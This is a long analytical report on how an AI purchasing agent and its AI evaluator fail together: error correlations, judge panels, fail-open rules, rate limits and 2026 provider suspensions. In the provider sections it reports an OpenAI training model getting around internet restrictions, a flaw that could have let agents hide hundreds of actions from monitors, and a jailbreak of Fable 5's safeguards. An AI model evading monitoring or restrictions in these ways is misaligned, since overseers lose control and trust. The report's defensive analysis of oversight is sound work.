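Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second checks miss a fault. The correlation between their misses, ρ (rho), is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two always miss together. When both checks miss 10% of faults, the square root is 0.09, so the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Faults that escape both | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
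|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The evaluator catches 90% of all faults in every row, so testing it alone would not reveal the loss. The loss depends only on which 10% it misses.

If the two checks have different error rates, the correlation can't reach 1. Suppose the agent misses 10% of faults and the evaluator misses 20%. The correlation can then be at most 0.67, at which point the evaluator catches none of the faults the agent misses. A correlation of 0.6 would therefore leave this pair with less protection from the second check than the pair in the table.

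### What nine judges are worth

B could run several models and let them vote. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges such a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The panel has n judges, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The formula compares how much the panel's average error varies by chance with how much it would vary if the judges were independent. Two judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.33 independent judges. As the panel grows, its effective number of judges approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel is worth more than two independent judges.

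Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives

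9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have been right on about 94%.

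Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. When Kohli had the judges reason step by step, their effective number fell to 1.94. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with an effective number of 1.93, because the most accurate judges tended to fail on the same pairs.

Other panels show a similar loss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tests judges that choose the better of two answers, and *SynthAVE* (2026) uses a panel of 21 judge configurations to validate e-commerce labels. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It reports only correlations, so the last figure in the table comes from applying the formula to them.

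| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 configurations labelling e-commerce data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine models comparing sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

For comparison, the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

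The effective number doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right on 93.3% of one set of questions. A panel of eleven leading and small models had an effective number of 3.8 but was right on only 91.5%, because some of its members were much less accurate.

Still, a weaker model can be the better second check. Errors by leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.07 on those questions. Suppose the agent's model is wrong 8% of the time, the average for the three leading models. A second leading model with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.56 would catch about 40% of its errors. A small model that is wrong 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, would catch about 55%. But the small model would also reject many good orders, which somebody would have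 to review.

### The common-shock model and the beta factor

A correlation doesn't explain why two checks miss the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander attribute it to shared components, using a common-shock model from reliability engineering. For any given fault, there is a probability γ (gamma) that something the two checks share makes both of them miss it. If that doesn't happen, each check misses the fault separately with probability q. This gives

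p = γ + (1 − γ)q

P(both miss) = γ + (1 − γ)q²

The beta factor is γ/p, the share of one check's misses that come from a shared cause. Suppose each check misses 10% of faults and beta is 0.90. Then both checks miss the same 9% of faults because of a shared cause. Each check also misses about 1% independently, and those misses hardly ever coincide. The second check therefore catches just under one in ten of the faults that the first one missed.

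| Beta factor | Missed by both for a shared reason | Missed by both in total | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.46 | 4.6% | 4.9% | 50.9% |
| 0.90 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.9% |

In this model, adding more evaluators that share the same components barely helps. With a beta of 0.90, at least 9% of faults escape however many evaluators B runs, because they all miss the same 9%. One independent evaluator would reduce the figure to 1%.

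Ghanem and Al-Bander use a beta of 0.90 for a check that runs on the agent's own model and 0.46 for one with a different model, maker and tools. In the invented example, B's gateway sends 70% of checks to model M, which the agent also uses, and 30% to the unrelated model N. If bad orders are equally likely to go to either model, the evaluator catches

0.70 × 9.9% + 0.30 × 50.9% ≈ 22%

of the faults that the agent misses. Suppose 10,000 faulty quotations arrive and the agent misses 1,000 of them. B-Check 2 would catch about 222, and 778 would go through. If the evaluator were independent, only 100 would.

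The 22% is a rough guide to how much is at stake, not a forecast. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed these betas, including the 0.90, and did not measure them on agents. When they varied the 0.90 from 0.80 to 0.95, the share caught on the agent's own model fell from about 20% to 5%, which would lower the result for the invented example from 29% to 19%.

There is some evidence for the beta of 0.46, which Ghanem and Al-Bander derived from Kohli's panel, but they rounded the panel's worth to two votes. Kohli's unrounded correlation of 0.391 gives a beta of about 0.42, at which the second check would catch 55% of the first one's misses. Kohli's judges classified sentences, and most were wrong on about a third of them, so the figure may not apply to an evaluator that misses a tenth of bad orders. Even so, 0.42 is far above the 0.005 to 0.05 that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives for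 combinations of different kinds of programmable electronics.

### An experiment with 18,000 missions

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail together. Each mission was a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. The first agent worked on the task and handed its result to the second. Ordinary code then checked whether each agent had followed its rules, so no judge's errors could affect the results.

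The researchers registered their main hypotheses before collecting the results. The first agent always used a small model from Mistral. The second agent used the same model, a different Mistral model or one from Google. There were 6,000 missions for each pair.

In the same-model pair, the first agent failed 39.4% of missions and the second failed 37.2%. If these failures had been independent, both agents would have failed 14.6% of missions, but both failed 36.3%. When at least one agent failed, both failed 90.0% of the time.

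| | Same model | Different model, same maker | Different model and maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent fails | 39.4% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| Second agent fails | 37.2% | 50.8% | 36.9% |
| Both fail | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Both would fail if independent | 14.6% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| Both fail, when either does | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

The second Mistral model in the fifth row was weaker and often failed on missions that the first agent got right. Those extra failures lower the percentage even if the two agents' failures are just as closely linked, so the row is not good evidence that a different maker is worse than the same one.

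The odds ratio avoids that problem. It is the number of missions both agents failed times the number neither failed, divided by the number only the first agent failed times the number only the second failed. Independent failures would give a ratio of 1. Changing the model reduced the ratio a great deal, but also changing the maker did not reduce it further by a statistically significant amount.

A second agent can give less protection even when its failures are less strongly linked to the first agent's. When the first agent failed, a second agent using the same model succeeded 8.0% of the time, and one using Google's model succeeded 12.7% of the time. One using the weaker Mistral model succeeded only 2.8% of the time, although the odds ratio linking its failures to the first agent's was much lower than for the same-model pair. If failures had been independent, Google's model would have succeeded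 on 63% of the missions the first agent failed.

The handoff complicates all these figures because a bad result from the first agent may cause the second to fail, even if the two share no blind spot. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran two smaller experiments in which the agents worked in parallel and never received each other's output.

In one experiment, three agents worked on each mission and ordinary code required two of them to succeed. When either of two same-model agents failed, both failed about 83% of the time. Replacing one with a different model reduced this to 62% if the new model came from the same maker and 64% if it came from a different one. Bad handoffs therefore can't explain the whole effect, though they may have made it stronger in the main experiment.

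In the other parallel experiment, which had two agents, using a different model again reduced the dependence. Changing the maker as well reduced the odds ratio a little further, but other measures didn't show the same pattern, so the researchers treat the effect of the maker as unproven. They tried only one substitute from the same maker and one from another, which is too few to conclude that the maker never matters. The substitutes differed from the original model in ability as well as origin.

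As a control in the three-agent experiment, two agents kept the same model throughout while the researchers changed the third agent's model. If the results had drifted because of the mix of tasks or the state of the servers, the link between those two agents should also have changed. None of fifteen comparisons showed a significant change.

No agent checked another's work in these experiments. B-Check 2 has instructions to look for faults, which might help it catch an error that a second worker would pass along. It also reads the agent's proposal, so a persuasive but wrong explanation could mislead it. The small Mistral model failed far more often than a buyer would accept from a purchasing agent.

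The missions came from only six task generators. If one or two kinds of task were too hard for any small model, all the pairs would often fail together for that reason alone. The differences between the pairs are therefore better evidence about the effect of sharing than the 90.0% figure.

### When separate programs fail on the same inputs

Two checks can miss the same faults even if they share no components. Engineers had hoped to make systems safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested twenty-seven separately written versions and found that some failed on the same inputs. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers could not assume the versions would fail independently.

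In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee had published a theory that explains such joint failures by how hard each input is. Let h be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. If two programmers work independently, the chance that both programs fail on an input drawn at random is

P(both fail) = (average of h)² + variance of h

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a 5% chance of failure, and 10% are hard, with a 55% chance. Each program then fails on 10% of inputs overall. Both fail on

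0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 3.25%

of them, more than three times the 1% that a buyer would get by multiplying the two failure rates. The correlation is 0.25, and the second program succeeds on only 67.5% of the inputs that defeat the first. Somebody who saw this correlation might search for a common supplier that doesn't exist.

Results from two checks alone can't separate difficulty from sharing. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and compare their common-shock model with one in which faults differ only in difficulty. They set both models to the same failure rate and the same correlation, about 0.44:

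| Number of checks | All miss, if the cause is a shared component | All miss, if the cause is difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

With two checks, the 22% in the invented example is the same whether the misses come from shared components or from faults that are hard to catch. The cause matters when the buyer considers a third check. If shared components cause the misses, another check with the same components is nearly useless. If difficulty causes them, each extra check still catches some faults, though fewer than an independent check would.

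### How much of the correlation comes from sharing

Comparing models from the same family with models from different families is one way to estimate the effect of sharing. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, made this comparison with fifteen models on two sets of exam-style questions. The table adds three other panels.

| Test | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
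|---|---|---|
| Kohli, comparing sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE*, labelling e-commerce data | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, choosing answers | 0.40 | 0.42 |

In the last row, the same-family figure is for Google's Gemini models and the cross-family figure is for leading models from different companies. In every row, most of the correlation remains when the models come from different families. The averages also hide large differences between pairs. The most closely correlated pair in Kohli's panel, and so the worst choice for a second check, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, although they come from different companies. The next two pairs also crossed families, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were at 0.44.

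These comparisons underestimate the effect of using the same model twice, because two models in one family usually have different weights. The handoff experiment did test the same model, and the correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for a different model from a different maker. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an intermediate case, in which two copies of one small model were trained the same way from different random starting points. Their correlation was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

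*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers far more models but uses a slightly different measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard of 349 models, this happened 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random choices. Coming from the same company raised the rate by about 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Together, these two factors account for less than half of the 29.6-point excess over chance.

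On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance. Two of the models, one from Google and one sold by the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two. An auditor who saw such a result for the agent and the evaluator should ask both sellers about their base models.

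Difficulty does not account for all the correlation that sharing leaves unexplained. Kohli tested this by sorting the sentence pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed about them, then shuffling each judge's errors among pairs of similar difficulty. This kept the effect of difficulty but removed other links between the judges, and the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adjusting for how difficult each question was for small models left the correlation between leading models almost unchanged on one dataset and reduced it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

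However, neither test measured difficulty for the language models themselves. A sentence that every person understands may confuse every language model. Under Eckhardt and Lee's theory, such a sentence would count as hard for this kind of program. The confusion could equally come from shared training data, because companies may train their models on much of the same public text, which a trace of suppliers would not list as a shared component. The available tests can't distinguish these explanations.

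Large groups of models also fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems. Of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. No method of voting or choosing among the 67 answers could have produced the right answer to those 17 problems.

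This looks more like the shared-component column in the earlier table than the difficulty column, because the failures persist as the number of models grows. But the models come from more than one supplier, and 17 problems is a small number. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so a person would need to check those problems by hand.

The evidence suggests that the buyer gains something by running the evaluator on a different model from the agent's, but much less than the drop from 9% to 1% expected under independence. A beta of about 0.4 may describe the overlap between unrelated models fairly well even if shared components don't cause all of it. In that case, removing the remaining shared components, such as a common cloud, would improve the evaluator's judgement less than the common-shock model implies. It would still reduce the risk of an outage that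 stops both products.

### Measuring one pair

The buyer can measure how often A-Buyer 3 and B-Check 2 miss the same faults without knowing why they do. One way is to prepare 1,000 quotations that each contain a known fault, run them through the agent, and pass the ones it misses to the evaluator. If the agent misses 100 and the evaluator catches 22 of those, the evaluator's estimated catch rate on faults the agent misses is 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 31%. That would rule out both the 90% expected if the two made errors independently and the 51% predicted for an unrelated model.

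The evaluator should receive the agent's proposal exactly as it would in normal use, including any explanation, since the explanation might influence its verdict. The buyer could then use B's routing record to see which of the 100 cases went to M and which to N. If M caught 7 of 70 and N caught 15 of 30, the buyer could tell from these separate results, but not from the total of 22, that sending more checks to N should help.

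Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the buyer should base them on past mistakes and include several kinds. The buyer should also check the results for each kind separately, because an evaluator might catch most arithmetic errors but approve every order with an unusual liability clause. These results are less certain because each kind has fewer cases. If the agent missed only 25 faults involving contract clauses and the evaluator caught 5 of them, the evaluator's true catch rate for such faults could be from about 9% to 39%.

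## What happens to the checks when a provider suspends or withdraws service

The buyer's measured catch rate, whether 22% or 90%, applies only while B-Check 2 is responding. When it can't respond, the agent either holds its orders or sends them unchecked. Every evaluator needs a rule for which of these happens, and the buyer should know the rule before the first failure.

### Stop or go on

A system fails closed if it stops when a check is missing, and fails open if it carries on. A-Buyer 3 fails closed if it needs an approval before it can place an order, and fails open if it can go ahead as long as no one objects. A may decide which applies, because its program places the orders, so the buyer should ask both companies what happens when a check is missing.

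An evaluator that is down 1% of the time is down for 87.6 hours a year. If the agent keeps placing ten orders an hour during those hours, 876 orders go out unchecked. Suppose 5% of the agent's orders are wrong and the evaluator normally flags 80% of those. About 44 of the 876 orders would then be wrong, and a working evaluator would have flagged 35 of them.

If nobody times a fraud for the outage, the share of bad orders that get through over the year rises from 20% to just 20.8%. The 87.6 hours could also come all at once, leaving more than three and a half days without a check.

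Holding orders until the evaluator is back also has a cost. In this example, each check has a 4% chance of catching a bad order (5% × 80%). If a bad order costs the buyer $1,000 on average, the check is worth $40 per order, so holding an order makes sense as long as the delay costs less than that. An order for office chairs can usually wait a day, but one for a hospital ventilator part may be too urgent to hold. The buyer can therefore set different rules for different orders. For example, it could let small orders through if the supplier accepts cancellations, then check them once the evaluator is back.

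OpenAI has a rule of this kind for monitoring its own models. Staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that a flag from the monitor is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The rule covers unresolved alarms rather than monitor outages, but in both cases nobody has a reliable verdict. IT Brief New Zealand describes another OpenAI monitor that can pause a session until the user reviews the case and decides whether the model continues. Here too the default is to stop, but the user who can lift the pause also wants the work finished.

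A rule to stop doesn't always work. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's training runs failed to stop automatically after an alert, which led to confusion about whether it should have stopped. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The buyer can test its own rule by switching the evaluator off and trying to place an order.

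### When a shared outage does no harm

Suppose the purchasing agent A-Buyer 3 and its evaluator, B-Check 2, both run on provider X, and neither has a fallback. When X fails, the evaluator can't check orders, but the agent can't place any either, so the buyer loses only time. If A then adds a fallback to provider Y and B does not, the agent will keep placing orders during every outage at X while the evaluator is unable to check them.

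The table gives the figures if each provider is down 1% of the time, independently of the other, and every fallback works.

| Arrangement | Unchecked hours a year, if the agent goes on | Hours a year without ordering, if the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Both on X, no fallback | 0 | 87.6 |
| Both on X, only the evaluator has a fallback | 0 | 87.6 |
| Both on X, only the agent has a fallback | 87.6 | 87.6 |
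| Agent on X, evaluator on Y, no fallback | 86.7 | 174.3 |

Using separate providers, as in the last row, reduces shared mistakes. But when Y fails, X is nearly always working, so an agent that continues is unchecked for almost as long as in the row above. If the agent stops instead, the buyer loses about twice as much ordering time as with a single provider. A buyer who pays for a separate evaluator therefore also has to decide what happens when only the evaluator is down.

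Even when an outage affects both the agent and its evaluator, some of the agent's work can go unchecked at the start or end of the outage. The agent may finish its work on an order just before X fails, so that only the request to the evaluator goes unanswered. Services can also recover at different times. During the outages of 3 September 2026, most Claude models came back before Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so an agent on a smaller model could have resumed while an evaluator on Opus 5 was still down.

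### Checks that only partly fail

An evaluator can also fail on some orders while its status page shows no problem. The effect depends largely on how the ordering program handles a missing verdict. A program that places an order unless the verdict is "reject" behaves the same as one that requires "approve", as long as every request gets one of those verdicts. If a request times out, the first program places the order and the second does not.

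Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send, can suddenly reduce the number of checks on a busy day. Suppose the agent and the evaluator both use the buyer's account, which allows 100 requests a minute, and each order takes eight requests from the agent and two from the evaluator. At ten orders a minute, the account can handle every request. At twelve, the agent needs 96 requests, and if those go first, only four remain for the evaluator. That is enough to check two of the twelve orders, so a 20% rise in orders cuts the share checked from 100% to 17%.

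Answers can also be cut short, because most model APIs let a program set a maximum length and the model stops there even in mid-sentence. If B-Check 2 writes "Approve, provided that the supplier confirms the new bank account" and the limit falls after the first word, the program receives an unconditional approval. If an evaluator lists its objections first and gives its verdict last, the verdict may be lost. APIs normally mark a shortened answer as incomplete, but the program has to check for the mark.

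Moving to a new model can introduce this kind of failure. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-5 accepted a reasoning setting called `minimal`, which is not among the settings for GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini. If B changed only the model name, Terra might refuse every request. Because the rule places an order unless the verdict is "reject", all of those orders would then go out without a verdict.

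Some actions may also never reach the monitor that should check them. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has told the two organisations that it patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes.

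The buyer can find most of these gaps by comparing two counts. If A's records list 1,000 orders and B's records list 988 complete approvals, at least 12 orders went out without complete approval. Matching the two sets of records by order number would show which ones.

### Provider decisions in 2026

A provider can also deliberately suspend or withdraw a working service, and the interruption often lasts longer than an outage. The table compares three such decisions with an ordinary model retirement.

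| Decision | What it covered | Notice | Effect on outside customers | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Both models, on every route | None | Everyone lost access | Fable 5 returned from 1 July |
| OpenAI plans to end Cursor's contract, 28 August | OpenAI models supplied through Cursor | 76 days | Existing models stayed available | A new agreement on 2 December |
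| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | Training, evaluation and use with tools | None | Apparently none | Work resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI retires GPT-5 and o3 | Both models on the API | Six months | Requests will fail | Shutdown due on 11 December |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a US government order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports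 that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Whoever was right, the customers had done nothing wrong and the servers were working.

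Government action needs to be treated as a separate cause because the usual protections against an outage don't work against it. The order on Fable 5 applied wherever the model ran, so a buyer who used it through both Anthropic and AWS would have lost access through both. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) that using several clouds doesn't protect a business from a regulatory decision about the model's provider. A different Claude model would have been an adequate backup this time because Anthropic's other models stayed available, but an order against the whole company could have made those unavailable too.

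Such an order could also cut off an evaluator but not the agent it checks, if the two belong to companies of different nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. If Anthropic had had such controls in June, American customers might have kept Fable 5 while others lost it. An American company's agent could then have kept placing orders after its evaluator, sold by a European company, had stopped working.

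The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. That is 432 hours, nearly five times the yearly downtime of an evaluator that is down 1% of the time. The damage to checks was probably small, because few buyers would have tested and deployed an evaluator that ran on a three-day-old model. Most could go back to the model they had used the week before. The same order would have disrupted their checks much more if the model had been in use for a year.

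The models came back in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, before anyone regained access to Fable 5. Fable 5 returned first on Anthropic's own platform, and the company promised to re-enable it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. An agent that used Fable 5 directly through Anthropic could therefore have resumed before an evaluator that used it through AWS.

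Fable 5 had also changed by then. Anthropic had added a safety classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A test from 10 June would therefore no longer have described the product customers got on 1 July. Subscribers on most plans could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and had to pay with usage credits after that.

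### OpenAI's pause on tool use

On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as Business Standard quotes it. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the gap was closed and carried out more security testing.

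A purchasing agent runs inference with tool use all day, so a buyer who read that sentence could have expected A-Buyer 3 to stop. Later evidence suggests that the pause applied only inside OpenAI. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that it had resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, also distinguishes these research settings from those in which customers use its released models. But OpenAI's September wording did not make that distinction clear, so a buyer would have needed to ask.

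The pause stopped some checks because it covered OpenAI's own evaluations of these models as well as their training. Like a fully shared outage, this was fairly safe because the work that would have produced new models to test stopped too.

### Cursor's cut-off date

A change of ownership led to the third decision. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI said on 28 August 2026 that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but said it would not supply Cursor with any future models in the meantime.

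Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The loss could still have been large for some customers. A developer who had Claude write code in Cursor and an OpenAI model review it would have lost the reviewer but could still have used Claude to write code. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models with their own API keys or through a cloud company, but someone would have had to set that up before 12 November.

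The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI announced an agreement that keeps its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds the GPT-6 family. The agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

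A customer who needed a replacement evaluator would have found the extension harder to plan around, in one way, than the deadline. In August, the customer had 76 days to find and test another model. For almost three weeks after 12 November, access could have ended at any time.

Anthropic had withdrawn access in similar disputes the year before. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes how Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's use of Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access after learning that OpenAI staff had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. OpenAI's comparison of its own model with Claude depended on access that a competitor could withdraw. B faces the same problem if it chooses a model from a rival of A's provider. The rivalry makes the two providers more independent,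 but it also gives one of them a reason to cut off a customer that the other acquires.

### One contractor, several developers

Model developers also hire outside firms to test their models, and competitors may hire the same firm. In 2026, Meta and Google each had an incident during tests run by the contractor Irregular, reportedly because of a misconfigured test environment. If both tests used the same faulty template, one mistake at Irregular would have affected both companies, even though they share neither a model nor a host.

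Public bodies can have the same role. The UK AI Security Institute tests models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to OpenAI, tests of GPT-5.6 Sol led to an incident, and the institute named as a possible contributing cause that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the open internet. Such a mistake can create a security problem and also distort the results, because a model that can look up answers online may score better in the test than it would at work.

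If A and B show the buyer reports from the same testing firm, both reports rely on the same test methods, with the same gaps. The buyer should therefore ask who ran the tests and add that firm to the trace.

### What each event does to three kinds of check

The table assumes that the event affects the evaluator and leaves the agent running.

| Event | Test before release | Model that scores finished work | Check at run time |
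|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | The test waits, and the release is late unless the company skips the test | Scores arrive late, but the model can still score the finished work | The agent stops or acts unchecked |
| Change | Earlier results may no longer describe the product | Scores from before and after the change are not comparable | The evaluator may approve orders it used to reject, with no alarm |
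| Withdrawal by a provider or government | Nobody can repeat earlier tests that used the model | The company needs a new judge and has to rescore old work for comparison | The agent stops until a replacement is ready, or acts unchecked for days or weeks |
| Compromise | An attacker can learn the test cases or alter the results | An attacker can raise or lower scores | An attacker can get bad orders approved or good ones blocked |
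| Contractor error | Several companies' products can pass the same faulty test | A wrong answer key distorts the scores of every client that uses it | The evaluator may go live with faults the test should have found |

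## Ways to separate the agent from its evaluator, and what they cost

The trace of A-Buyer 3 and B-Check 2 showed that model M, host H and the buyer's log account could each defeat both products. B could remove M and H from the evaluator's path by having its gateway send every check to model N on host K. On the rough figures used earlier, the evaluator would then catch about 51% of the agent's mistakes instead of 22%. But an outage at K would stop every check instead of 30% of them, and both products would still write to the same log account.

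### What each measure removes

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A different base model for the evaluator | Model M | Host H, the log account, overlapping training data |
| Fixed-rule checks on the most important fields | Any model, for those fields | The evidence the rules read, and mistakes in the rules |
| A different operator | Host H | M's blind spots, the log account |
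| Separate accounts and administrators | The log account, and any login that both products use | M and H |
| Staggered updates | The risk that one new version reaches both products at once | Every shared component, and the mistakes it already makes |
| An evaluator on the buyer's own machines | The outside operator and updater | M, if the buyer runs the same weights |
| A fallback that excludes the agent's provider | H, when the evaluator's usual host fails | Whatever the two share on ordinary days |
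| Records that neither provider can alter | The chance to rewrite history unnoticed | Everything that affects the decisions themselves |

A buyer choosing a different base model should test it, because the maker's name is a poor guide to whether its errors will differ. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared judges from the Qwen and Gemma families. The larger Qwen judge's errors were more like the Gemma judge's than the other Qwen judge's. Replacing the larger Qwen judge with a two-stage check raised the score by 10.0 points when the check's errors were least like the judge's, and by 3.0 points when they were most alike. The comparison covered only six set-ups. Retraining the agent's own model is a weak substitute for using a different one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a second judge trained from the same base with a different random start added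 only 0.11 to the panel's effective number of judges.

Fixed-rule checks can confirm that the bank account matches the supplier register, or that price times quantity equals the total. Models are less dependable at arithmetic, and different models tend to fail on the same problems. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested models on 500 everyday calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models' results. In the earlier example, a rule that blocks any order without a delivery date would have stopped all 50 bad orders that the shared model's update introduced.

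A rule covers only what its author included, though. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) tested several ways of approving changes that an agent proposes to cloud systems, such as deleting old backups. They invented 500 cases and reported results on 370 that they had not used for tuning. One method was a mixed panel of two to seven reviewers drawn from different models. Each reviewer had its own role, and some roles could veto a change.

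| Who approves the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules alone | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model, reviewing itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel that uses one model throughout | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The gap between the two panels overstates the value of mixing models, because the one-model panel used a compact model while the mixed panel could also draw on two leading ones. When He and Yu dropped the diversity requirement and kept the rest of the design, the panel approved 6.9% of unsafe changes. The 34.7% miss rate for fixed rules is also odd. Such rules give the same answer every time, so they should miss a whole number of the 120 unsafe cases, but 34.7% of 120 is 41.6. The data He and Yu plan to release may explain this.

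Using a different operator protects against outages and serving faults, as long as it doesn't rent from the old one. Separate accounts also need separate administrators, because someone with rights over both can still delete both by mistake. *Update On Managing Risk Related To Third-Party Service Providers* (Landrum, 2025) summarises October 2025 guidance from New York's financial regulator, which recommends asking whether a supplier's staff use unique, traceable accounts and whether the supplier keeps audit trails. The buyer could ask the same questions about its own IT department.

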